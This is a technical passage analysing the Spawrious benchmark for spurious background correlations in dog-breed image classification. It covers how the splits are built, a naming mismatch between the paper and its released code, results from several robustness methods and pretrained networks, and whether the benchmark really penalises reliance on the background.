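According to Lynch and colleagues, the change from 97% to 87% should enable a robustness method to detect that the correlation is spurious. The change provides less evidence than it appears to, because only the frequency of each background differs between the two environments. In O2O-Easy, a desert image always shows a bulldog, and a beach image is equally likely to show any of the four breeds. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, is designed to find features for which the same classifier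 is best in every environment. The background meets that condition here, so in principle the method would not reject it. A method that compares error rates between environments has more evidence to use, because the accuracy of the background-only rule falls from 97.8% to 90.3%.

The shared beach background gives more direct information, because only the dog predicts the label there. About 8% of the training images are of this kind, but the training set contains no images from the test groups. In Waterbirds, a method can give more weight to the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and the test set includes the same kind of image. In O2O-Easy, it has to learn from bulldogs on beaches and then recognise bulldogs on dirt, a background that appears only behind labradors in training.

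### What each one-to-one split tests

The table below shows each breed's own background in training and, after the arrow, its only background in the test. The last row gives the background that all breeds share in training.

| Breed | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert → dirt | mountain → jungle | jungle → mountain |
| Dachshund | jungle → snow | beach → dirt | mountain → snow |
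| Labrador | dirt → desert | dirt → beach | snow → desert |
| Corgi | snow → jungle | jungle → snow | desert → jungle |
| Shared background | beach | desert | beach |

In O2O-Easy, pairs of breeds swap backgrounds between training and test. Bulldogs and labradors swap desert and dirt, while dachshunds and corgis swap jungle and snow. In O2O-Hard, the backgrounds rotate among all four breeds, so bulldogs get the dachshunds' mountain, dachshunds get the labradors' snow, and so on. In both splits, each breed's test background belonged to a different breed in training, so a classifier that relied only on the background would get every test image wrong.

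In O2O-Medium, corgis appear on snow in the test, but no breed appeared on snow in training. A classifier can't have learned to associate snow with the wrong breed, so this group tests a new background instead of a reversed correlation. If the classifier fails, it may be because the snow is unfamiliar or because it relied on the jungle to recognise corgis, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

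Mountains, the bulldog's training background, don't appear in the O2O-Medium test, so the test correlation between bulldogs and mountains is undefined rather than negative. The other three breeds each have a reversed pair. For example, jungle backgrounds appear with corgis in training and with bulldogs in the test. This satisfies the formal definition, which requires a reversal only for some pairs.

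The average score on O2O-Medium combines three breeds shown on another breed's training background with one, corgis, shown on snow, which is unfamiliar from training. A classifier that used only the background would get the first three breeds completely wrong, but its predictions for corgis would depend on which training background the snow resembled. If it guessed evenly among the four breeds for corgis, it would average 6.25% over the whole test. Accuracy for each breed is therefore more informative than the average here. Worst-group accuracy is also ambiguous unless the researchers name the breed.

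### Many-to-many correlations

A many-to-many (M2M) correlation links two breeds to two backgrounds. Split the breeds into sets C₁ and C₂, and the backgrounds into sets B₁ and B₂. An M2M challenge then requires, for both i = 1 and i = 2,

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S\in B_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y\in C_i]\big) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S\in B_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y\in C_i]\big) = -1$$

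In training, for example, bulldogs and dachshunds might always stand on dirt or in a jungle, while labradors and corgis always stand in snow or on a beach. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. Each pair makes up half of the images, so the correlation between breed pair and background can go from +1 in training to −1 in the test.

Lynch and colleagues argue that this structure can't be broken down into one-to-one correlations. Taken literally, though, their O2O definition also covers it. A bulldog stands on dirt in half of its training images, and a quarter of all images show dirt. The correlation for this single pair is

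$$\frac{\frac{1}{8}-\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}} = +\frac{1}{3}$$

In the test it is −1/3, so the sign changes as the O2O definition requires. The important difference is that in an M2M split, the background narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't determine which one is correct once the training environments are pooled. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 50% of the training images right, and it would have to use the dog's appearance to do better.

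The classifier must learn to tell a bulldog from a dachshund and a labrador from a corgi to classify the training images, but it doesn't need to learn to tell a bulldog from a labrador, because their backgrounds always differ. The two sets share no background and, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds, there are no exceptions for a robustness method to learn from. If the classifier relies on the background to choose the set, it will get every test image wrong, however well it can tell apart the two breeds in each set.

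The paper's table lists the following splits. The background before the slash is used in the first training environment, and the one after it is used in the second. In the test, each breed's images are split equally between the two backgrounds after the arrow.

| Breed | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | dirt / jungle → snow, beach | desert / mountain → dirt, jungle | beach / snow → desert, mountain |
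| Dachshund | jungle / dirt → snow, beach | mountain / desert → dirt, jungle | beach / snow → desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow / beach → dirt, jungle | dirt / jungle → desert, mountain | mountain / desert → beach, snow |
| Corgi | beach / snow → dirt, jungle | jungle / dirt → desert, mountain | mountain / desert → beach, snow |

In M2M-Easy and M2M-Medium, the two breeds in a set swap backgrounds between environments. In M2M-Easy, the dogs on dirt are all bulldogs in the first environment and all dachshunds in the second. A method that compares the environments can therefore learn that dirt doesn't identify the breed.

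In M2M-Hard, the two breeds in a set share one background within each environment. In the first environment, a beach image is equally likely to show a bulldog or a dachshund, and the second environment has no beach images. No background is paired with different breeds in different environments, so a method that looks for such changes has less to detect.

This difference matters only to methods that use the environments. ERM pools them, and under either arrangement each breed then appears equally often on both of its backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues tried mixing the two arrangements in early experiments, which made little difference to their results.

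Neither arrangement exposes the classifier during training to the change it will face in the test. In both environments of M2M-Easy, every image with dirt or jungle shows a bulldog or a dachshund. Comparing the environments can show that a single background doesn't reliably predict a breed, but not that the link between these two backgrounds and these two breeds is also unreliable.

### Two sets of names for the same splits

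The names of the M2M splits in the paper's table don't match those in the released code:

| Bulldogs and dachshunds in training | Labradors and corgis in training | Name in the paper's table | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt, jungle | snow, beach | M2M-Easy | M2M-Hard |
| desert, mountain | dirt, jungle | M2M-Medium | M2M-Easy |
| beach, snow | mountain, desert | M2M-Hard | M2M-Medium |

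The code also makes the breeds in a set swap backgrounds in all three M2M splits, so it doesn't produce the shared arrangement that the table lists for M2M-Hard. The O2O splits are the same in the code and the table.

The table's headings are probably wrong. The paper gives an M2M-Hard example in which the classifier labels a bulldog on snow as a labrador, and attributes the error to the labradors on snow in the training set. That fits the code's version of M2M-Hard but not the table's, in which the bulldogs themselves stand on snow in training. The paper's description of the environments also assigns the shared arrangement to Medium, and the code uses the same name for the split with those backgrounds.

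Researchers who load the data with the released code get the code's names for the splits. Liu and colleagues list the splits under those names, and *Automated Background Swapping* notes the disagreement and follows the code. A published M2M-Hard score therefore usually refers to bulldogs and dachshunds whose backgrounds change from dirt and jungle to snow and beach. Comparing scores from two papers requires checking the backgrounds as well as the names.

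### How the difficulty levels were chosen

The splits labelled "hard" have the same correlation strength as the others of their type. All three O2O splits have the same 97% and 87% environments, and all three M2M splits go from +1 to −1, so the formal definitions don't explain why one split should be harder than another.

Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by trial and error, without a theory that predicted which combinations of breed and background would be difficult. They settled on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard during development. For the other four splits, they tried 20 random combinations for each type of correlation and chose which to keep based on how an ERM classifier performed.

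Twenty trials cover a small part of the possible arrangements. In an O2O split, any of the six backgrounds can be the shared one, and the four breeds can then take four of the remaining five in 120 ways, which makes 720 training arrangements. For an M2M split, there are three ways to divide the breeds into pairs and 90 ways to give each pair two backgrounds, which makes 270 arrangements. The three published M2M splits all pair bulldogs with dachshunds, dirt with jungle, snow with beach, and desert with mountain, so they don't test whether a different pairing of breeds would change the results.

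Lynch and colleagues chose the Hard splits partly by how ERM performed on them, so ERM's low scores there are partly a result of the selection. This also biases the comparison with other methods against ERM. If they had selected the combinations on which GroupDRO did worst, GroupDRO would probably look worse.

Chance may also have affected the selection, because accuracy varies between training runs. If all 20 combinations were equally difficult and their scores differed only by chance, the lowest score would still be about 1.9 standard deviations below the average, and that combination would look harder than the rest. Retraining would remove that bad luck from the score, but the split would keep its name. For M2M, Lynch and colleagues already had the Hard split and needed easier ones, so they may have selected combinations on which ERM did unusually well by chance.

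The search was guided by ERM's accuracy, which can be low either because the classifier relies on the background or because the dogs are hard to recognise against it, as with a white labrador in snow. The labels "Easy" and "Hard" alone therefore don't show that a classifier relies more on context in a Hard split.

The order of difficulty also changes between experiments. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and in *Automated Background Swapping*, ResNet-50 trained with ERM had lower worst-group accuracy on O2O-Medium than on O2O-Hard.

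If a difficulty scale kept the breeds and backgrounds fixed and changed only the correlation strength, the cause of any change in difficulty would be known. The existing images would be enough for this, because Spawrious has at least 3,168 images of every breed on every background. For example, a designer could keep desert as the main background for bulldogs and increase the share of bulldogs on the beach from 1% to 20%. The correlation between bulldogs and desert would then fall from 0.99 to 0.87, while the test images stayed the same.

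## What training methods score on Spawrious

In 2023, the best method that Lynch and colleagues tested averaged 68.93% on M2M-Hard. By 2026, a version of CLIP had averaged 94.0% on M2M-Hard without training on any Spawrious images. The two classifiers learned from different data in different ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress in robustness methods. Many comparisons on this benchmark have the same problem, because scores depend on the pretrained network and the images used to select the final model, sometimes more than on the training method.

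### What the methods penalise

Lynch and colleagues compared ERM, GroupDRO and four methods that add a penalty to the average training loss. Each penalty compares the two training environments and discourages features that behave differently in them. If Ω is the penalty and γ is its weight, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the same last layer to be the best one in every environment. Checking this directly at every training step would be slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a cheaper test. It multiplies the classifier's output scores f by a number w and checks whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the loss L_e in environment e:

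$$\Omega_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{e}\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

If the last layer is already the best one for an environment, rescaling its scores can't help, so the term for that environment is zero. On the O2O splits, a rule that uses only the background can also bring the term close to zero.

CORAL compares the features themselves. Let μ_e be the mean of the network's features in environment e, and C_e their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Apart from scaling constants, the penalty is

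$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2$$

In O2O-Easy, CORAL's penalty discourages reliance on the background, whereas IRM's does not. Suppose one feature equals 1 for desert images and 0 for all others. Desert images make up 24.25% of the first environment and 21.75% of the second, so the feature's mean differs between them, which increases CORAL's penalty. A feature that equals 1 for bulldogs and 0 for other classes has a mean of 25% in both environments, so it adds nothing to the part of the penalty that compares means. The desert feature's mean differs by only 2.5 percentage points, so its effect on training depends on γ.

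MMD-AAE uses a broader measure of distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be the features of two random images from the first environment, b and b′ those of two from the second, and k a similarity score that is high when two feature vectors are close:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

The result is zero when the features have the same distribution in both environments. With a suitable k, it also detects differences between distributions with the same means and covariances. "AAE" stands for adversarial autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input and reconstructs it. The adversarial part pushes the compressed features towards a distribution chosen in advance.

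CausIRL mixes features from all environments into two pools and penalises the distance between the pools. This takes one distance for any number of environments, whereas comparing ten environments in pairs would take 45. Spawrious has only two environments, so pairwise comparison also takes one distance, and CausIRL loses this advantage and closely resembles the other two distance-based methods.

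In the M2M splits, the link between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds is the same in both environments, so none of these penalties targets it. When bulldogs and dachshunds swap dirt and jungle backgrounds between environments, the covariance between "dirt" and "bulldog" changes from 3/16 to −1/16, which CORAL can detect, but the covariance between "dirt or jungle" and "bulldog" stays at 1/8. Any improvement these methods make to M2M scores must therefore be less direct.

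### The 2023 experiment

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18, both pretrained on ImageNet, on Spawrious. They used the implementations of the methods in DomainBed, a code library for comparing methods across training environments. DomainBed's GroupDRO treats each environment as one group, so it can shift weight between the two environments but can't separately weight the dogs on the shared background.

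The learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) were chosen using 20 random trials with ERM. Each of the other methods then had ten more trials for its own settings, such as γ. To save computing time, settings were tuned only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard and reused on the other splits of the same type.

The Spawrious paper selected models by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. This avoids using information about the test environments, but it is a poor way to find the model that relies least on context. All the methods reached 98–99% in-distribution accuracy, and a rule based only on the background would get about 94% on the pooled one-to-one (O2O) environments. So a setting that made the network ignore the background would improve validation accuracy by almost nothing.

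The table shows ResNet50's accuracy on the test environment, averaged over all its images. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.49% | 76.60% | 71.32% | 83.80% | 53.05% | 58.70% |
| GroupDRO | 80.58% | 75.96% | 76.99% | 79.96% | 61.01% | 60.86% |
| IRM | 75.45% | 76.39% | 74.90% | 76.15% | 67.82% | 60.93% |
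| CORAL | 89.66% | 81.05% | 79.65% | 81.26% | 65.18% | 67.97% |
| CausIRL | 89.32% | 78.64% | 80.40% | 85.76% | 63.15% | 68.93% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.81% | 75.33% | 72.66% | 80.55% | 59.43% | 54.39% |

ERM's accuracy was about 27 points lower on O2O-Hard than on the in-distribution test, and about 40 points lower on M2M-Hard. The robustness methods recovered part of the lost accuracy. CausIRL beat ERM by 9.1 points on O2O-Hard and by 10.2 points on M2M-Hard.

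The paper's abstract says that no method exceeded 70% on the hardest split, which is correct for M2M-Hard. Elsewhere the paper extends the claim to the "Hard-splits" in general, but every method scored above 70% on O2O-Hard. The claim does hold for M2M-Medium, where the best score was 67.82%. ERM, CORAL and CausIRL all scored lower on M2M-Medium than on M2M-Hard, so the Medium and Hard labels don't reliably show which of the two splits is harder, even in the original experiment.

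ERM scored higher on M2M-Easy than on any O2O split, so M2M correlations aren't always harder than O2O correlations. The low M2M scores come from the other two splits, which have the same correlation strength as M2M-Easy but pair breeds and backgrounds differently.

The results on the O2O splits fit the calculation for CORAL, which improved on ERM by 12.2, 4.5 and 8.3 points. IRM was slightly worse than ERM on two of the three splits and 3.6 points better on O2O-Hard. The pattern is less clear on the M2M splits. CORAL gained 12.1 points on M2M-Medium and 9.3 on M2M-Hard, although matching the environments doesn't directly discourage reliance on the link between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds. The matching may have reduced reliance on background features in general, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

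Differences of a few points may be due to chance. The paper's table gives ERM's accuracy on O2O-Hard as a percentage, with a spread of 0.09. The spread is probably a fraction, meaning nine points, since a variation of less than a tenth of a point between training runs would be unusually small. If so, CausIRL's lead on O2O-Hard is about the same size as the variation in ERM's score.

### A larger network, and a vision transformer

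A larger network helped every method except MMD-AAE. The figures below are averages over all six splits:

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.09% | 70.16% | 59.44% |
| GroupDRO | 63.53% | 72.56% | – |
| IRM | 60.57% | 71.94% | – |
| CORAL | 70.75% | 77.46% | – |
| CausIRL | 70.52% | 77.70% | – |
| MMD-AAE | 71.93% | 70.20% | 60.36% |

The paper gives CausIRL's ResNet50 average as 77.20%, but the method's six scores average 77.70%, which puts CausIRL just ahead of CORAL instead of just behind it.

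MMD-AAE ranked first with ResNet18 but fifth of six with ResNet50, only 0.04 points above ERM. IRM rose from last place to fourth. Its score on M2M-Medium went from 42.43%, the lowest of any method with ResNet18, to 67.82%, the highest with ResNet50. With changes this large, it is hard to tell from results on a single network which method is better. Only CORAL and CausIRL were well ahead of ERM with both ResNets.

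MMD-AAE's decline might come from an interaction between the penalty and the larger network, or from poor settings. Ten trials don't cover many combinations of settings, and the validation accuracy used to choose among them was close to its maximum for every method. A larger search for MMD-AAE's settings on ResNet50 would help separate these explanations.

Lynch and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines information from all of them. Although it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, with ERM it scored 3.7 points lower than ResNet18 and 10.7 points lower than ResNet50. On M2M-Hard it reached only 44.99%. They took these results as evidence against the view that transformers are generally more robust to spurious correlations. But they tested only one transformer, with two training methods,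 and other pretrained transformers have since scored much higher.

### Which breed the classifier chooses instead

Wrong answers contain more information than a single accuracy score. A confusion matrix shows how often the classifier predicts each breed for images of each actual breed. In O2O-Hard, reliance on the background makes a specific prediction for every row:

| Actual breed | Test background | Breed with that background in training |
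|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Jungle | Bulldog |

Lynch and colleagues found that ERM's most common error on O2O-Hard was labelling dachshunds as labradors. This error was predicted, because the test dachshunds stand in snow, which was the main background for labradors in training. They also show pictures of bulldogs on mountains that the classifier labelled as dachshunds. The classes are balanced in training, so the errors can't come from a bias toward a more common breed.

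The most common error matches the prediction, but that is only weak evidence by itself. There are 12 possible wrong combinations of actual and predicted breed, and four of them fit the background hypothesis. If all 12 were equally likely to be the most common error, one of those four would come first a third of the time. A stronger test would add up the errors in all four combinations and compare their share of all errors with the third expected if errors were spread evenly.

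The direction of the errors is more useful. If the classifier mistook dachshunds for labradors only because they look alike, it should also mistake many labradors for dachshunds. If it relied on the background, it should mistake labradors for corgis instead, because the test labradors stand in the desert, which was the corgis' background in training. Resemblance alone would therefore be a poor explanation if the classifier often mistook dachshunds for labradors but rarely the reverse. O2O-Easy can't provide this evidence because pairs of breeds swap backgrounds there. For example, if the classifier confused dachshunds and corgis in both directions, the cause could be the swapped backgrounds or the short legs of both breeds.

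Even a one-way error doesn't prove that the background caused it. The generator might draw dachshunds with longer legs in snow than elsewhere, which would make them look more like labradors. Retraining on evenly mixed backgrounds would test this. The classifier might also predict "labrador" too often when its confidence is low, which checking how often it predicts "labrador" for the other breeds would test.

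The same analysis is less informative for the M2M splits. In the M2M-Hard example of a bulldog in snow misclassified as a labrador, corgis also appeared in snow during training, so two of the three possible wrong answers would fit the background explanation. Errors unrelated to the background would therefore fit it about two-thirds of the time.

### Worst-group accuracy on all six splits

The 2023 scores are all averages. Liu and colleagues also reported worst-group accuracy when they tested SupER on Spawrious. Each O2O test has four groups and each M2M test has eight.

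On Spawrious, SupER prompts CLIP with "a dog" to get a map of where the animal is. The prompt doesn't mention a breed, so CLIP helps locate the animal but doesn't directly provide its breed. SupER splits the network's features into two sets, each with its own breed classifier. Training encourages the first classifier to use the areas highlighted on CLIP's map and the second to use the rest of the image. At test time, SupER keeps only the first classifier.

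All methods in the next table use ResNet-50. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) trains an ERM classifier and uses its predictions to find images of the same class that probably belong to different groups. It then trains a second network to give those images similar features.

| Method | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
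|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.4 / 85.5 | 63.4 / 76.7 | 71.1 / 82.0 | 72.9 / 89.5 | 52.7 / 74.5 | 50.7 / 70.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.7 / 92.7 | 67.2 / 89.5 | 76.4 / 86.5 | 74.3 / 89.4 | 55.7 / 77.3 | 49.9 / 68.4 |
| IRM | 78.4 / 87.3 | 64.5 / 76.9 | 64.9 / 82.7 | 77.9 / 90.9 | 57.1 / 76.7 | 50.7 / 71.2 |
| CnC | 90.0 / 94.4 | 73.5 / 87.8 | 81.3 / 89.6 | 82.8 / 92.6 | 62.5 / 80.8 | 78.7 / 88.8 |
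| SupER | 82.7 / 90.9 | 80.3 / 90.1 | 83.8 / 90.5 | 87.4 / 94.9 | 83.4 / 91.6 | 79.9 / 91.4 |

SupER had the highest worst-group accuracy on every split except O2O-Easy, where CnC scored 7.3 points higher. SupER's scores also varied less across the six splits, ranging from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 50.7% to 78.4% for ERM.

On M2M-Hard, SupER beat CnC by only 1.2 points, and both methods' scores varied by almost five points between runs. Liu and colleagues describe SupER as 25.8 points ahead of the best competing method there, but that is its lead over the best method that uses group labels, which CnC doesn't need. SupER's clearest lead was on M2M-Medium, where it beat CnC by 20.9 points.

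How much group labels help depends on the available training groups. Upweighting, which uses these labels to give images from smaller groups more weight, raised worst-group accuracy on O2O-Easy from 78.4% to 87.4%, even though the small training groups show dogs on the beach and the test has no beach images. Giving more weight to dogs on a shared background apparently helped the network recognise them elsewhere. On all three M2M splits, upweighting scored exactly the same as ERM, because every training group there has 3,168 images and there were no smaller groups to upweight.

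Using a vision-language model doesn't guarantee good results on M2M splits. GALS, which also uses one to guide the network's attention, reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% on O2O-Hard but 46.9% on M2M-Hard, below ERM. SupER's results also depend on the prompt. Replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered its worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Using two or five prompts instead of one lowered it by about 2.5 points on average and by more than nine points on M2M-Medium.

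These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, even for the same method. ERM with ResNet-50 averaged 79.8% over all six splits in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which is 9.6 points higher than ERM in 2023 and higher than any robustness method in the original experiment. The different M2M names don't affect this average because it includes every split.

One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the images in each test group for validation and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on those images was highest. The final test used different images, but the validation set contained the same unfamiliar pairings of breeds and backgrounds, so they could reject models that failed on those pairings. The 2023 selection procedure could not do this. Liu and colleagues also searched different learning rates and merged the two training environments into one set, so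 the experiments don't show how much each change contributed.

The SupER evaluation instead measures how well a method can do when some labelled images from the new environment are available for choosing a model. SupER doesn't use group labels to adjust its parameters, but its reported scores still benefit from them through model selection. SupER and ERM both went through this selection, so comparing their scores with each other is more informative than comparing either with the 2023 table.

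### Newer pretrained networks

Newer networks recognise the dogs much better, but a classifier trained on top of them can still pick up the spurious correlation. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested two families of pretrained vision transformers on O2O-Hard and M2M-Hard: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In most of their tests, they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features.

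The table again gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The small DINOv2 network has 21 million parameters and the giant one has 1.1 billion.

| Classifier | O2O-Hard | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2, linear classifier | 71.7 / 80.5 | 25.0 / 66.6 |
| Giant DINOv2, linear classifier | 77.7 / 87.8 | 52.4 / 79.7 |
| Giant DINOv2, last layer trained on balanced groups | 89.9 / 95.7 | 73.9 / 88.0 |
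| Giant DINOv2 on selected crops | 79.9 / 89.2 | 64.6 / 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP, linear classifier | – / 71.0 | – / 50.6 |
| OpenCLIP, no training on Spawrious | 82.0 / 89.8 | 82.1 / 92.4 |
| OpenCLIP on selected crops, no training on Spawrious | 85.0 / 92.8 | 85.4 / 94.0 |

Without training on Spawrious, OpenCLIP averaged 92.4% accuracy on M2M-Hard by comparing each whole image with phrases such as "a photo of a corgi" and choosing the closest match. A linear classifier trained on Spawrious, also using whole images and the same image network, scored only 50.6% on the same test. OpenCLIP can recognise most of the dogs, so something about training on Spawrious made the classifier worse.

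The spurious correlation probably explains most of that 41.8-point gap. The comparison is imperfect because one classifier comes from text and the other from labelled images. A linear classifier trained on evenly mixed backgrounds would be a better control.

Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy on the worst group. The smallest of four DINOv2 networks averaged 66.6% on M2M-Hard but got only 25.0% of its worst group right, the same as guessing. Larger networks usually did better, but not always. The other three DINOv2 networks, in order of increasing size, averaged 73.4%, 81.9% and 79.7%.

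The low score for ViT-B/16 in 2023 isn't good evidence about transformers in general. A DINOv2 transformer of about the same size averaged 73.4% on M2M-Hard with only its last layer trained, compared with 44.99% for ViT-B/16. The experiments differed both in pretraining and in whether the rest of the network was kept fixed, and together these differences clearly have a large effect.

### Balancing groups and cropping out the background

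Retraining the last layer on balanced groups gave the best O2O-Hard score in the table. This makes sense because balancing increases the share of each breed's training images with the shared background from about 8% to 50%. On M2M-Hard, however, the training groups are already the same size, so balancing can't explain why the worst-group accuracy of the giant DINOv2 network rose from 52.4% to 73.9%.

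The improvement probably comes from other parts of the procedure. Rammohan and colleagues standardised the features, used a penalty that sets many of the classifier's weights to zero, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. They tuned the penalty on held-out images from the training environments, so the improvement didn't come from seeing the test backgrounds. A plain linear classifier with the same penalty and averaging would be a fairer baseline.

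The paper's own method, *A²*, removes much of the background before classification. The small DINOv2 network produces an attention map that shows which areas contribute most to its summary of the image. The method crops one or two squares around the areas with the most attention, enlarges them, and passes them to a second network. With two crops, the classifier receives only about 10% of the image area.

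Accuracy depends heavily on which area is cropped. With the giant DINOv2 network as the classifier, worst-group accuracy on O2O-Hard was 79.9% with crops chosen by the small network, 73.8% with crops chosen by the giant network's own attention, 43.5% with centre crops and 25.9% with random crops. The classifier scored 77.7% on the whole image, so the small network's crops improved it by only 2.2 points on this split, compared with 12.2 points on M2M-Hard.

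Adding more of the image lowered accuracy in a related test on O2O-Hard. Using the small DINOv2 network both to choose crops and to classify them, Rammohan and colleagues obtained the following averages:

| What the classifier sees | Share of image area | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One crop | 8.2% | 91.5% |
| Two crops | 16.3% | 88.3% |
| Three crops | 24.5% | 87.0% |
| Four crops | 32.7% | 86.0% |
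| Whole image | 100% | 80.5% |

This is what we would expect if the extra area mostly adds misleading background. But cropping also magnifies the dog. Enlarging the whole image from 224 to 518 pixels on each side, with all the background still present, raised accuracy from 80.5% to 86.2%. Some of the benefit of cropping may therefore come from making the dog larger.

iFAM, a separately trained attention method, had higher worst-group accuracy than *A²* on both splits. It learns which parts of the image to keep and then trains a classifier on those parts. On M2M-Hard it reached 71.4% or 72.4%, depending on its settings, compared with 64.6% for *A²* with a trained classifier. On O2O-Hard its better setting was less than a percentage point ahead. iFAM trains its whole network on the benchmark, while *A²* trains only the last layer, so the methods differ in how much they train as well as in how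 they find the dog.

### Pawrious is a different benchmark

Pawrious uses a modified version of the Spawrious image generator, but its task is much simpler. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) created it in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* with two classes, companion dogs and working dogs, and two backgrounds, snow and jungle. In training, 90% of companion dogs are in snow and 90% of working dogs are in the jungle. The remaining 10% of each class have the other background, so all four combinations of class and background appear in training. Random guessing scores 50%.

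They built it to test a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image for concepts that people can understand and then uses those scores to predict the class. Their version, SEG-MIL-CBM, divides the image into segments and scores the concepts in each one separately. If g_{i,y} is the evidence for class y in segment i, and α_{i,y} is the weight given to that segment, the final score for the class is

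$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y}$$

When the dog and the snow are in different segments, the model can give the snow a low weight. A model with one set of concept scores for the whole image doesn't separate the two. The formula also shows how much each segment contributed to the prediction.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.55% | 98.59% |
| GroupDRO | 86.67% | 90.83% |
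| Label-Free concept model | 46.67% | 94.67% |
| Post-hoc concept model | 19.26% | 91.20% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 87.41% | 97.73% |

SEG-MIL-CBM scored less than one point higher than GroupDRO in the worst group and 6.9 points higher on average, without using group labels in its training objective. The worst-group difference is too small to establish that its way of combining segments is more robust. SEG-MIL-CBM also relies on several large pretrained models to find and outline the segments, and ERM and GroupDRO don't use these models.

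Average scores on Pawrious can't be compared with those on Spawrious, because the common pairings still dominate the Pawrious average. ERM got 1.41% of all the images wrong but 24.45% of its worst group, so that group can make up at most 5.8% of the images (1.41 / 24.45). With balanced classes and a 90% correlation, each rare group would make up 5%. The Pawrious average is therefore close to in-distribution accuracy, whereas the Spawrious tests reverse the training correlation.

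The post-hoc concept model's results are unusually clear evidence that it relied on context. Its worst-group accuracy was 19.26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it systematically misclassified that group. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this to concept scores that preserve the difference between snow and jungle. By contrast, none of the average Spawrious scores in this section is below the level expected from guessing, and the lowest worst-group score equals it. Those classifiers still identify many dogs correctly on a misleading background, so it is harder to tell how many of their errors the background causes.

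## Does Spawrious penalise reliance on the background?

A benchmark penalises reliance on the background if classifiers that use the background score lower than they would by ignoring it. Dogs that are hard to recognise would also lower scores on Spawrious, so low scores alone don't establish that the benchmark penalises reliance on the background. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading out-of-distribution datasets and concluded that most probably don't change the spurious correlation in a way that harms a classifier that uses it.

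### How far the correlation has to change

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the audit, gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet. But if tubes are just as common in the test images, relying on them raises its score.

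The audit calls such a benchmark misspecified. The definition compares two ideal predictors, both as accurate as possible on the training distribution. One of them, f_all, may use every feature that predicts the label there, while f_core may use only features that stay predictive. A benchmark is well specified if

$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{all}}) < \text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{core}})$$

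According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark penalises reliance on a spurious correlation only if the correlation reverses in the test or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

A small model shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier gets one measurement of the object and one of the background:

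$$x_{\text{core}} = u\,y + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad x_{\text{bg}} = v\,y + \text{noise}$$

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so u and v set how informative the object and the background are. In the test, v becomes rv. With r = 1 the correlation stays the same, with r = 0 it disappears, and with r = −1 it reverses completely.

The best classifier for the training data computes u·x_core + v·x_bg and predicts the sign of the result. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The classifier's test accuracy is then

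$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u^2 + r\,v^2}{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}\right)$$

A classifier that uses only the object has an accuracy of Φ(u), whatever r is. It does better when

$$r < \frac{u}{u+\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}$$

For u = 1 and v = 2, the threshold is 0.31:

| Background correlation in the test | r | Uses both measurements | Uses the object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
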